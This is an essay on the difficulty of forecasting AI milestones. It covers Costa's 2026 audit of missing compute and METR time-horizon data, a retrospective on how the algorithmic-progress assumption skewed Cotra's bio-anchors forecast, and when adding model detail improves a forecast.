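Fabricio Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from past events, but found that the public data would not support his analysis without strong extra assumptions. He describes the audit he did instead in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026). He selected 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, recorded 144 events up to 12 August 2026, and checked whether the measurements that forecasters want to combine exist for the same systems.

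To relate training compute to METR's time horizons, for example, a forecaster needs both numbers for each system. Costa's counts imply the following breakdown.

| | Both known | Only compute known | Only horizon known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

So only seven of the 62 systems can be used directly. None of the closed systems from 2026 in Costa's sample has a published compute estimate, so the missing values reflect companies' disclosure habits and can't be treated as random. Costa notes that the companies may have much better data.

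Costa also tested whether new versions of a benchmark keep the old scale. Seven systems had horizons on both METR's original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that holds generally, a doubling time of 207 days on the old suite would become 172 days on the new one, without any change in the systems themselves. Seven systems are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. Costa estimates that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, depending on the benchmark, to reliably detect a 10% change in scale.

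Costa's best-known figure is that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%, came from METR. This probably overstates the concentration. Counting both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems gives exactly 52, and METR reads both from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would give 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose the sample by hand, partly to study compute and time horizons, so these percentages describe his records and not AI research as a whole. The concentration is still a reasonable concern, because 26 results from one set of tasks can all share the same error.

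Costa writes that a forecast based on release dates can still be useful when nobody knows the compute, as long as the forecaster states which test version, tools and budget it relies on. He would also count changes in the tests toward the margin of error, which would widen many published ranges.

### How one number moved a forecast by a decade

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of biological anchors, the best-known compute forecast, shows how much can depend on a single estimate. She estimated how much effective compute AGI would need and how fast effective compute was growing, then combined the two to get a median date in the early 2050s. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI.

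The forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper. But they assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a threefold gain. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute, the distance Alexander mentions, getting there would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold rate and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

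| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting that one number accounts for most of the change. By contrast, a tenfold error in the estimate of the compute AGI requires would move the date by less than two years at the original growth rate. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible of Cotra's comparisons barely changes the forecast, although critics had paid a lot of attention to the stranger ones, such as the 10^45 operations of evolution.

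Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for AGI. Alexander thinks the mistake was to measure progress on a task that had become easy, since efficiency improves faster on harder ones. This fits Hernandez and Brown's warning that they had probably underestimated progress. But their unadjusted rate is only about 68% a year, and using it would have cut the 22 years to about 18.

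Adding detail did not fix the error. The feedback from AI research in Davidson's later model moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer data into Davidson's model, it moved to 2030. It is too early to call the 2030 forecast a success, because AGI has not arrived and the date only matches what many people now expect.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have favoured a date that sounded reasonable. If so, a higher estimate of algorithmic progress might have led Cotra to adjust something else. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on that number because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that her later update changed about five other things, all bringing the date forward, so the model did have room for adjustment. The influence of social pressure is hard to test, but it is a real risk for any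 model with many inputs that nobody can check.

### When does more detail help?

Cotra's model had no list of problems, but it predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well. A partial model can work when the quantity it tracks changes steadily. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that extending a trend line is one of the most reliable ways to forecast, provided the forecaster has some idea of what would stop the trend.

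He also thought that a model with only compute or only algorithms was "kind of doomed". Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so doubling either has the same effect. The measured gain from algorithms over five years was far more than twofold, which he said would have been small enough to treat as a minor detail. Adding algorithmic efficiency to a compute model is therefore worth the extra uncertainty.

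Breaking a forecast into parts helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose a modeller replaces a direct estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 4 with the product of four numbers, each uncertain by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is also uncertain by a factor of 4. With nine numbers, it is uncertain by a factor of 8. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product of just four numbers can be off by a factor of 16. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one.

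In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets AI do more research with the same compute and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. A separate number sets the strength of each effect. If these numbers are 1 and 0.5, and only people can do 40% of the tasks, a 10% improvement in technology gives about 10% more AI research per unit of compute and reduces the human-only share to about 38%. The distinction bears directly on newly solvable problems, and it matters because the remaining human tasks can hold back the rest of the research.

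The new number improves a forecast only if someone measures how the human-only share changes. With data only on total research output, a strong efficiency effect and a weak capability effect may fit as well as the reverse, so the identification problem returns. Even then, the model is useful for showing which measurement is missing. The model is still incomplete, because it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops progress.

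When the data don't show which of two models is right, Hernandez recommends keeping both. He suggested keeping a fast view of AI progress, based on compute, and a slow view in which researchers mostly measure progress on the less important problems. Suppose the fast view gives a 40% chance that AI will solve a certain problem within a year, the slow view gives 10%, and the two views seem equally likely to be right. The combined chance is 25%. If AI solves the problem within the year, the weight on the fast view should rise from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, the weight should fall to 40%. Writing down a few such predictions in advance may reveal more about which view is right than adding another parameter to either model.

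How much detail a model needs also depends on what people will do with it. Hernandez said that forecasters often neglect to ask how likely an event would have to be before someone acted differently. A funder who would support the same research at any probability above 5% does not need a model that can distinguish 20% from 40%.
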